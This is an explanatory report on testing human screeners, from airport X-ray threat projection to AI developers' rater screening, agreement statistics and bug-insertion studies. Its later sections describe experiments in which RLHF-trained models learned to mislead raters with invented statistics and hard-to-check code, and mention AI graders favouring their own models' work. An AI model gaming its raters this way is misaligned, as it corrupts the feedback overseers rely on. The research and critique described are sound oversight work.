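Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested both measures by changing screeners' criterion directly. In one condition, 31 professionals worked as they would at a checkpoint. In the other, they were to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten of them hardly changed how often they rejected bags, so the analysis left them out. These are the other 21 screeners' average results for threats they knew from training, with d′ and dₐ calculated from the averages:

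| Instruction | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | dₐ with s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work as usual | 79% | 9% | 2.15 | 1.95 |
| Clear only if every object is recognisable | 90% | 25% | 1.96 | 2.04 |

Both rows describe the same screeners, who took longer over each image in the second condition and had presumably not become worse at recognising weapons. Across individual screeners, the fall in d′ was statistically significant, but the change in dₐ was not. If the rows belonged to different people, the first would score higher on d′ and the second higher on dₐ. The second would also score higher in a projection system that recorded only hits, despite rejecting 160 more harmless bags in every 1,000.

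In a second experiment, 124 screeners rated their confidence in each decision, and s averaged 0.54. This supports dₐ for baggage, but the question isn't settled. In their meta-analysis, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable change in d′, which fits an s of 1, although many of the studies they included used letters, shapes or medical images. Sterchi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners had a lower d′ when threats were rare, the opposite of what Buser found.

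They advise calculating the result with s at both 0.5 and 1. If the ranking of two screeners reverses between the calculations, an employer shouldn't treat either as better. Confidence ratings would help because they let a tester draw each person's ROC curve instead of assuming its shape.

### Unrealistic and familiar images

Projection can measure the wrong skill if screeners recognise the software's mistakes instead of the weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 24% had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle, and that 26% showed an implausible situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Altogether, they judged that 34% had at least one of these problems.

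The share was 65% when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when the threat was in a bag. Putting threats in bags more often would therefore help, although screeners might stop paying attention to trays if threats never appeared there. Airports whose screeners work in a separate room can also use complete stored images of bags containing weapons, which staff can check in advance. This wouldn't work at an ordinary checkpoint, where the screener can see that the bag on the belt is different.

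Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projected threats. Even if all their misses were among the 66% of images that were not judged unrealistic, they would still have caught about 82% of those. Visible flaws could therefore have raised the score by at most about six percentage points, which is a real problem but does not make the score worthless. This calculation leaves out flaws that screeners respond to without noticing.

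Repetition may be a bigger problem. The software at this airport showed each stored threat about 375 times a year on average, across all the screeners. In the experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, screeners working as usual caught 79% of threats they knew from training but only 58% of new ones, with the same false alarm rate. The new items may simply have been harder to recognise. But Donnelly and colleagues describe another study in which part of the benefit of practice was specific to the images people had practised on. Unless an airport keeps adding new threats, its scores will probably come to overstate how well screeners detect weapons they have never seen. Programmers who check AI-written code could similarly learn to recognise the bugs a company plants most often.

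### How many projections a score needs

Airports project threats onto only about 1% to 4% of images, so evidence about any one person builds up slowly. If a screener examines 400 images in a shift and 2% contain a projection, it takes about 13 shifts to collect 100 results. Suppose the airport requires a hit rate of at least 80%, and all the images are equally hard (these figures are invented). Luck would then affect the decision as follows:

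| Projections | Screener with a true hit rate of 88% falls below 80% | Screener with a true hit rate of 75% reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7% | 38% |
| 100 | 1% | 15% |

Hofer and Schwaninger analysed up to seven months of projection data and found reliabilities below 0.58 for cabin baggage. Buser estimated from a large dataset from a European airport that reaching a reliability of 0.7 takes about 100 projections per screener. Reaching 0.9, close to the reliability of the American doctors' licensing exam, would take nearly 400, according to the standard formula relating a test's reliability to its length. A hundred results may be enough to decide which screeners' work to review more closely, but they are weak grounds for dismissing anyone.

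A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, so Buser also examined whether projection results predicted results in covert tests with real objects. Buser's thesis work led to the conclusion that projection can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect real threats, and Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) published the analysis as *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that screeners who do better on projected threats also do better in a certification test. Both findings support using projection to compare screeners, but they do not show that someone who catches 88% of projected threats would catch 88% of real ones.

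### Whether projection improves detection

Defenders of projection argue that it helps screeners as well as testing them, because it makes threats less rare. The smartphone game suggests that raising a threat's frequency from almost nothing to 1% could help a lot. But 1% to 4% is still low. In the first baggage experiment, people missed 30% of targets at 1%, and most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed were between 2% and 5%. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff, who worked on the game study, thinks searchers respond to how often each particular item appears. If so, projecting many guns may do little to help screeners find explosives.

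Short bursts with many threats may work better. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners examined five sets of bags, with threats rare in all but the fourth. The screeners detected more of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. In earlier laboratory work, bursts with feedback were the only one of several remedies that increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. The bursts probably lower the criterion without improving anyone's ability to recognise weapons. For the screener with a d′ of 2, raising detection from 50% back to 84% would add 136 needless searches per 1,000 harmless bags, which many airports might accept.

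Projection also gives screeners feedback that they would otherwise rarely get. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect this to improve motivation and detection, but they base this on research into other kinds of work. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every decision was associated with a larger rise in the criterion. They attribute this to the fact that most of the messages confirm that a harmless image was harmless, which teaches people how rare targets are. Projection avoids most of these messages because the system shows none when a screener clears an ordinary bag. When a screener rejects a bag that has no projected threat, the message could still discourage them from rejecting the next one. Neither study compared screeners who worked with projection to those who worked without it.

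Adding a second screener might improve detection as much as inserting test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) found that inserting test cases into a screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every case. An organisation that can afford two reviewers may therefore need planted errors mainly to measure how well each reviewer works.

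## How AI developers screen and monitor their raters

Companies that train AI models use raters' choices to teach a model which answers to give. To check the raters, they plant test cases among real tasks and pay a second person to repeat the work, much as airports and breast screening services do. They have published far less about how well their raters do than the screening services have.

### OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT

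InstructGPT was a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates for the work that trained the model went through four checks:

- They flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or sexual passages, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers.
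- They ranked several AI answers to the same request, and OpenAI again measured agreement with its researchers.
- They wrote their own replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for 75% agreement on the first two checks and an average score of 6 on the third, but it treated these as soft cut-offs and made the final choice subjectively. The researchers' own labels served as the answer key, so a candidate who noticed a problem the researchers had missed would have lost marks. The fourth check measured candidates' confidence, not their ability. OpenAI used it because it wanted a team that could recognise offence to many different groups but could not legally hire by demographic group.

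The raters who passed OpenAI's screening agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (plus or minus 1.5 points). OpenAI also hired unscreened raters from the same suppliers to test whether the model would please people who had not helped to train it. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (plus or minus 1.3 points). The agreement rates therefore provide no evidence that the screening worked. They don't prove that it failed, because it selected people who agreed with the researchers rather than with one another, and the two groups may have compared different answers. OpenAI could have tested the screening by giving both groups the same outputs with known errors and comparing their hit rates and false alarm rates.

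Poor results can come from the instructions rather than the raters, so a developer should check what it asked its raters to do before blaming them. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what it really cared about. A rater who followed the training instructions could have rewarded a helpful answer that contained a false claim. OpenAI also stopped asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", because they had to guess how somebody would use it, and instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output encouraged violence.

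### Physicians and other professionals

As models improved, developers needed raters who could judge specialist work. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how AI models answer health questions, relies on physicians who decide whether an answer meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%. Its reanalysis of 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians found a split verdict in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. The two sets of figures presumably use different measures of agreement. An AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

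GDPval, another OpenAI test, compares AI models with professionals in 44 occupations on tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes recruitment in more detail than most papers do. Experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged 14. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and OpenAI chose fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks. It then recruited additional experts as graders. They compared a model's work with a human professional's, without labels, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

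The graders agreed 70.8% of the time, by a measure that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Choosing at random among the three answers would score about 56%. Agreement was therefore modestly above chance, even though the graders had years of experience and spent an hour on each decision. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As models get better, graders will probably agree less even if they are just as careful. The graders may also have guessed which model they were reading, since Claude's work often used the first person and Grok's sometimes mentioned Grok by name.

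Neither agreement figure shows how often the raters were right, and developers keep much other information private. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on training models with human feedback, that as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Outsiders also don't know how the makers of the latest models balance human preferences against AI-generated ones. A regulator assessing whether a company's raters were good enough would first have to ask how much of the training depended on them.

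### What a qualification task can miss

A qualification task is a short test that candidates take before a developer gives them paid work. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, used one to choose crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs, from the platform Prolific. The workers had to find mistakes in short computer-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports by comparing them with the underlying data. All applicants spoke English as a first language and had an approval rate above 99% on at least 100 earlier jobs. After a tutorial, they marked the errors in five texts, and 50 of the 230 passed.

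The researchers later checked a sample of 108 annotations that the successful candidates had made in the main task. They judged only 49 (45.3%) to be correct. Another 17 identified a real problem but put it in the wrong category, 4 were partly correct, 31 were wrong, and the researchers could not decide about 7. Counting the miscategorized and partly correct annotations too, about 65% were at least partly right. Because the sample is small, the true share of fully correct annotations could easily be anywhere from 36% to 55%. The sample also includes only passages that workers had marked, so it doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

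The task was hard for the researchers too. They scored candidates against their own annotations using F1, a number between 0 and 1 that falls when someone misses errors or marks things that are not errors. Candidates needed more than 0.5 to pass. But when seven of the researchers annotated the same 12 texts, their average agreement with one another was only 0.444. Some of them might have failed the test if a colleague had written the answer key. The weakness lay in the key and the instructions, so a stricter pass mark would not have fixed it.

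Another study found that suitable people can do very well on a screening test and then fail when the AI model changes. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to decide whether articles were written by a human or an AI model. Each set had 60 articles, half of them by AI. In the first set, four readers who never used chatbots for writing identified 57% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI, little better than guessing. Their confidence still averaged 4 out of 5. A fifth reader, who edited AI-written text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers recruited four more people with similar experience, and all of them did well on the same articles.

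These five experts then read four more sets, some of them from other models. One expert's results went like this:

| AI articles written by | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 93.3% | 0% |
| o1-Pro | 16.7% | 0% |
| o1-Pro, told to sound human | 0% | 3.3% |

After three sets, any employer would have considered this expert qualified. But the expert had come to rely on signs of informality, which the newer model could produce. The other four experts mostly remained accurate, and a majority vote among the five misjudged only one article out of 300. A rater's qualification should probably lapse when the developer brings in a new model, and a panel is safer than one person, even one with an excellent record.

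### Hidden questions, second raters and adjudicators

Once raters have started work, a developer can mix in questions to which it already knows the answers. Kasner and colleagues put 7 texts that they had annotated themselves into each batch of 32. That is expensive, since more than a fifth of the paid work produced no new data. Seven questions are also fewer than the ten slides in the Pap smear test. If a company requires 75% correct, a rater must get at least six of the seven right, and one who is right 85% of the time will fall short in 28% of batches. As with Pap smear readers, it makes more sense to pool results over time than to dismiss people over one bad batch.

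Developers also have to keep raters from recognising the hidden questions. Raters on the same project may compare notes, and if a question comes up twice they can guess that it is a test. Peh and colleagues note that secure testing programmes publish their frameworks and evidence but keep live questions and answer keys secret. A harder problem is that developers prefer questions with undisputed answers, for the same reason that Pap smear testers drop slides on which readers disagree. A rater can do well on such questions but badly on the subtle errors that the developer needs human judgment to catch.

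Duplicate rating, in which two people judge the same output, needs no answer key. If they disagree, an adjudicator (usually someone more senior) decides. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and each rater catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 111 outputs, including 21 of the 50 errors. Both will flag another 24 or 25 errors and approve the remaining 4 or 5, which nobody will look at again. But if they always overlook the same errors, 15 will get through, as many as with one rater. A second rater is therefore most useful if she has different training or tends to miss different errors.

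A developer can also use a statistical model to settle disagreements between raters. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, build on a popular method that estimates each rater's hit rate and false alarm rate and gives more weight to better raters. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong. Rater A catches 90% of errors, raters B and C catch only 30%, and all three wrongly flag 5% of correct outputs. If A flags an output and the others approve it, a majority vote would pass it. But A is 18 times as likely to flag a wrong output as a correct one (90% against 5%), while B and C each approve wrong outputs about three-quarters as often as correct ones (70% against 95%). Given all three judgments, there is a 52% chance that the output is wrong. Han and colleagues also account for item difficulty, which the older method ignores, and warn that the "gold standards" used in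 training are often biased and almost always noisy.

### Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement has the same flaw as percent correct. If two raters each approve 95% of outputs at random, without reading them, both will approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% and both will flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they will agree 90.5% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieve:

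κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two raters judge 1,000 outputs as follows:

| | B approves | B flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| A flags | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Raters A and B agree on 940 of 1,000 outputs, or 94%. Because each approves 95%, chance agreement is 90.5%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. The low kappa makes sense because A and B agree on only 20 of the 80 outputs that either of them flagged.

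The HealthBench physicians do about as well by this measure. They decided that a criterion was met in 77% of judgments, so two physicians would agree by chance about 65% of the time. They actually agreed in 77.5% of cases, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.37 if nearly all cases had two physicians.

Kappa has a drawback too, because it depends on how many outputs are wrong. Consider two raters who each catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct outputs, with independent mistakes. If half the outputs are wrong, their kappa is 0.58. If 5% are wrong, it falls to 0.33, although the raters are just as good. A minimum kappa of 0.6, for example, would therefore be stricter for a developer with a good model than for one with a bad model. The same thing happens with longer scales when most outputs get top marks. In one set of ratings from 1 to 7, two raters gave the same score for factual accuracy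 68.5% of the time, but a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses was only 0.50.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Raters who share a false belief will agree on the same wrong judgments. The inexperienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues took a neutral tone and unusual words as signs of AI, and thought people write more grammatically than AI models do, when the opposite is true. Two such readers would probably agree that a sober newspaper article was AI-written. Similarly, if no rater on a project looks up citations, all of them may approve an answer that cites an invented study. Training can make this worse, because some models learn to persuade raters that wrong answers are right.

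High agreement can also hide a badly designed question. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate social media comments for signs of hate speech. The models agreed well on a question about violence (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa), but not every step from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" marked a more hateful comment. Human raters had also used the five possible answers to a question about genocide out of order, so the questionnaire's designers had to merge them into two.

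### Disagreement without a mistake

Raters can disagree because one of them has made a mistake, the case leaves out something they need to know, or they want different things from an AI system. In HealthBench, missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement (odds ratio 2.55), while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference (1.01). Physicians who don't know the answer can still agree that a chatbot should admit doubt, and criteria about hedging produced the least disagreement of any group. Developers could reduce disagreement only slightly by writing fuller cases, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

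Most of the rest was specific to the case. Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict it from the medical specialty, the length of the answer or the wording of the criterion. Each physician judged a case only once, so the researchers also couldn't tell a considered difference of opinion from inattention. A developer could find out by asking the same raters again some weeks later. If a rater reverses her verdict without any new information, at least one of her answers was a slip. If she changes it after seeing a fact she had overlooked, the first answer was an error. If she knows all the facts and still gives the same answer, she probably holds a different view from her colleagues.

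When raters disagree about whether a chatbot should tell a frightened patient the bare odds of survival, an adjudicator can set a rule, and a rater who then ignores it makes a mistake. But setting the rule doesn't show that the rater who disagreed with it was wrong. OpenAI's test of candidate raters for InstructGPT didn't separate mistakes from differences in values when it compared candidates' views on sensitive speech with its researchers' views. A candidate with different ideas of what is offensive could have failed without misreading anything. In a survey of 19 of the raters, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. For questions like these, recording that six out of ten raters objected would be more informative than reporting a single correct answer.

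### Severe raters and halo effects

Some raters give lower marks than others for the same work, which psychologists call severity. Correlations do not detect it, because a rater who takes two points off everything still ranks outputs in the right order. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 AI models that marked Brazilian school essays. Their correlations with human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Trained people can differ much less in severity, and two who marked a set of English essays differed by about 1% of the scale.

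A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences their scores for separate qualities. For example, a rater might give an elegant summary high marks for accuracy even though it contains an invented fact. In Sunkavalli's study, asking the AI models to score each quality separately halved the effect. With human raters, a developer could have one person check the facts and another judge the style.

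The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity and removes its effect from the scores. It comes from educational testing, where examiners have to mark essays fairly even though no examiner reads them all. For a yes-or-no rating, it says:

log(chance of approval ÷ chance of rejection) = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater

On a longer scale, the model subtracts one more term for each step, since it may be harder to earn a 7 rather than a 6 than to earn a 3 rather than a 2. Suppose model A's answers have a quality of 1 and model B's have a quality of 2, the difficulty is 0, and two raters have severities of −1 and +1. The chances of approval are then:

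| | Lenient rater | Severe rater |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's answers | 88% | 50% |
| Model B's answers | 95% | 73% |

If the lenient rater judges only model A and the severe rater judges only model B, the developer will see approval rates of 88% and 73% and choose the worse model. To correct this, it needs some answers that both raters have judged, because otherwise it can't tell whether model B's lower rate is due to worse answers or a harsher rater. If both judge a sample of model A's answers, the lenient rater approves 88% and the severe rater 50%, a difference of 2 on the statistical model's scale. Adding 2 to the severe rater's result for model B raises it from 73% to 95%, which is what the lenient rater would have given.

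The correction works only for differences between raters. If all of them give too much credit to confident writing, the Rasch model will treat confidence as part of quality. The model also usually assumes that a rater's severity stays the same, but Peh and colleagues note that severity can drift over time and needs monitoring.

### Do rater effects change which model wins?

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied this method to data OpenAI published from an earlier project on summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, which included AI models, human writers and a program that copied an article's first three sentences.

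T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both of these and the human writers. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also kept to the middle of the scale. This habit, known as centrality, makes good and bad summaries look more alike. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that a developer who relied on raw averages might choose the wrong system.

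There are good reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every source's average by a similar amount, and severity alone should not have changed the order much. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each source because they could not estimate one that covered all 19, and scores from separate models may not be comparable. No independent measure of quality shows which ranking is right. The researchers describe their work as a proof of concept.

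The method seems more useful for finding raters who need help. Simple agreement figures would show only that something was wrong, but the Rasch model shows that Rater 10 avoids the ends of the scale, which a supervisor can discuss with them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure. That rule will always flag somebody, however good the raters are, so a flag should lead to a conversation rather than a dismissal. To compare AI models fairly, a developer can avoid much of the problem by having every rater judge outputs from every model.

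Rater severity also mattered much less in HealthBench. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points. One likely reason is that the physicians only had to decide whether an answer met a criterion, which leaves less room for personal habits than a scale from 1 to 7.

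### Fraud and hidden chatbot use

All these checks assume that the person who passed the test is the one doing the work. A rater can get a friend to take the qualification task, click through without reading, or hand the job to a chatbot. An interview and a background check, like those for GDPval, make impersonation harder but don't stop raters from skipping the reading or using a chatbot. Russell and colleagues mention an earlier study in which crowdworkers spent only a few seconds on long texts they were supposed to read. Lambert writes that data companies have also repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until customers threatened legal or financial action, though that may reflect poor management as often as fraud.

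The number of raters who now secretly use chatbots is hard to estimate, because they will not admit it in a survey and a click on the better of two answers leaves no text to examine. Kasner and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that crowdworkers widely used language models for writing tasks, and they expect the practice to grow. But that study is old and did not cover rating.

Crowdworkers have a strong incentive to let an AI model do their work. In the error-marking task, they took about two minutes per text and cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, while a small OpenAI model annotated the same number for $3.60. Hidden questions might not have exposed a worker who used such a model. The researchers checked annotations from this task and a second one, and judged 49.5% of the AI models' annotations to be correct, slightly more than for the human workers. Those models date from early 2025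 or before, and a worker using a current one would probably find the qualification task easier than an honest candidate would.

Some uses of AI are fine. Kasner and colleagues, for example, recommend letting a model mark possible errors for people to correct. But AI use does harm when a developer pays for independent human judgment and unknowingly gets a chatbot's. Raters who use the same chatbot will make the same mistakes, so agreement and kappa will go up while the data get worse. A sudden rise in agreement should therefore make a developer suspicious. The chatbot may also rate answers like its own too highly. GDPval's automated grader, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts when judging work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often prefer their own responses.

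Many projects ask raters to explain their choices in writing, partly to make sure that they have read the material, but a chatbot can now write the explanation too. Experienced readers might detect this. In the study by Russell and colleagues, five experts deciding by majority vote caught nearly all the AI articles and accused none of the 150 human authors of using AI. But they judged whole articles, and a rater's comment may be two sentences long. Individual experts were also less reliable than the panel, and one wrongly accused 30% of the human authors in one set. That error rate is far too high to justify withholding a rater's pay on one reader's judgment.

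To check whether raters rely on chatbots, developers could ask each rater to do a small part of the work under supervision, on a computer without access to other software, and compare the results with the rater's usual work. The supervised work would show how well the rater judges AI outputs unaided. A large drop in accuracy would not prove that the rater had been using a chatbot, because some people work badly when watched.

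## Experiments with misled raters and inserted bugs

Raters can get worse at their job even if they stay honest and careful, because the model they judge keeps changing. Developers train models to earn approval, and a model can earn more of it by being right more often or by making mistakes that are harder to notice. In 2024, researchers tested how well people judged a model's answers before and after such training. The same year, OpenAI had people insert bugs into code and measured how many reviewers found with and without an AI assistant. The models in both experiments are long out of date, but the experiments raise problems that still apply to testing raters.

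### Training a model on approval

The concern is with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices, then adjusts the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model will probably fail to penalize the kinds of mistake that raters miss.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a given problem.

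For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's earlier judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Instead, they observed that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, and they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests in the official set. Passing those tests predicted raters' verdicts better (correlation 0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49), and almost as well as another rater's verdicts did (0.63).

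People without a time limit had supplied the answer key for both tasks. Three to five of them had decided the right answer to each reading question. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, which averaged 34 in number.

The raters were 35 freelancers for the reading task and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering for the programming task. All had passed a trial round of ten items, after which the researchers dropped 10 other freelancers and 10 other students for reasons such as agreeing blindly with the model or submitting work that appeared to come from ChatGPT. Raters had 3 minutes for each reading answer and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

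### What the raters missed

Wen and colleagues call it a false positive when a rater approves a wrong output. In a test of error detection, this is a miss, so the hit rate is 100% minus their false positive rate.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Hit rate, before and after | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments of arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 59.0%, 34.9% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
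| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 53.3%, 29.8% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 70.4%, 52.1% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The paper's summary gives the increases as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved about 60% more of the wrong outputs in both cases. On reading questions with two possible answers, one group was wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

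On programming, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and mistaken judgments by 14.4, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Nearly all the extra approvals must therefore have gone to wrong programs. If the raters had only become more lenient, they would also have rejected fewer correct programs, so they had become worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones. If about 35% of the programs were correct both times, the raters' d′, which measures this ability, fell from roughly 0.9 to less than 0.5.

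Carelessness does not explain the increase in raters' mistakes either. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The increase was not limited to a few gullible raters, since between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes after the model was trained, depending on the task and the reward.

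The raters' comments suggest that the model learned to invent plausible statistics and stick to one answer. Before training, its invented evidence was sometimes nonsense, and it might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. Its programs also became harder to read after training, which led raters to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves. One wrong program from the trained model passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

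### The time limit and the flawed training

The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or roughly 3,700 words. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read that much, but the raters had three minutes, enough to search for a quotation but not to read the whole text. The time limit was the same before and after training, so it can't by itself explain the fall in the hit rate. But the fall might have been much smaller with more time, which the researchers did not test. The result is stronger evidence about hurried rating, which is common on public comparison sites, than about work such as GDPval's, where graders spent over an hour on each comparison.

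Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more damaging objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the training code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that the model could seldom have worked out the answer. They estimate that this affected 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

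Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena version with complete passages, a newer base model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The flaws alone therefore may not explain the original result, which could also depend on the older model. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the test with human raters.

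*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the original researchers' reply. The researchers say that cutting long texts short is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people have no time to check long articles. This defence is only partly convincing, because their own raters could consult the passage on screen, while the reward model stood in for a rater who never checks anything. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

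The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models, but it doesn't change the finding that raters approved many more wrong outputs from one model than from the other. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some independent evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together. In its experiment, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to over 80%, but the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric. The experiment did not measure whether people noticed the misleading language.

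Why a model has become more persuasive matters little for certification. The same people, with the same screening and time per item, caught 70% of wrong programs from one version of a model and 52% from another. A certificate based on the first result would have overstated their detection rate for the second version by 18 percentage points.

### Hiding bugs in code

If people miss too many errors, a developer can give them an AI assistant that also looks for errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on faulty code. Testing it required code with known bugs, so contractors took programs written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug into each, and described the bug as if they had found it in a colleague's work. To exclude easy bugs, they also tried to make sure that an AI critic missed each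 one at least once in three attempts.

Other contractors, from the group that rated ChatGPT's training data, then reviewed the code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run it and consult manuals. Some worked alone, while others started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could delete, edit or add to them. Another set of contractors compared the finished reviews without knowing who or what had written them. They judged whether each review mentioned the known bug, missed anything serious, or included trivial complaints or nonexistent bugs.

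CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than people working alone. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally, the comparison came out like this:

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | About the same as the team | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | Much higher than people alone | In between |

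CriticGPT caught more bugs than people partly because it had a lower threshold for reporting a problem. McAleese and colleagues found that reviews with more comments were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. They thought unaided people caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments. A lower threshold doesn't fully explain how well people did when working with CriticGPT, though. When CriticGPT worked alone at a setting that produced as many false complaints as these teams did, it covered fewer of the serious problems. People seem to have helped by deleting incorrect comments.

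Reviewers working with CriticGPT helped less by finding problems it had missed than by rejecting false ones. They often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own, and the teams covered no more serious problems than CriticGPT did alone. An employer who certified such a team would mostly be certifying the AI's ability to find bugs and the person's ability to reject false reports.

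In a separate test on difficult competition problems, an early critic made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either.

### Inserted bugs and natural ones

The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones and more severe on average. Inserted bugs may not always be harder, though, because the study could only include natural bugs that a rater had already noticed. It left out natural bugs that every rater had missed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

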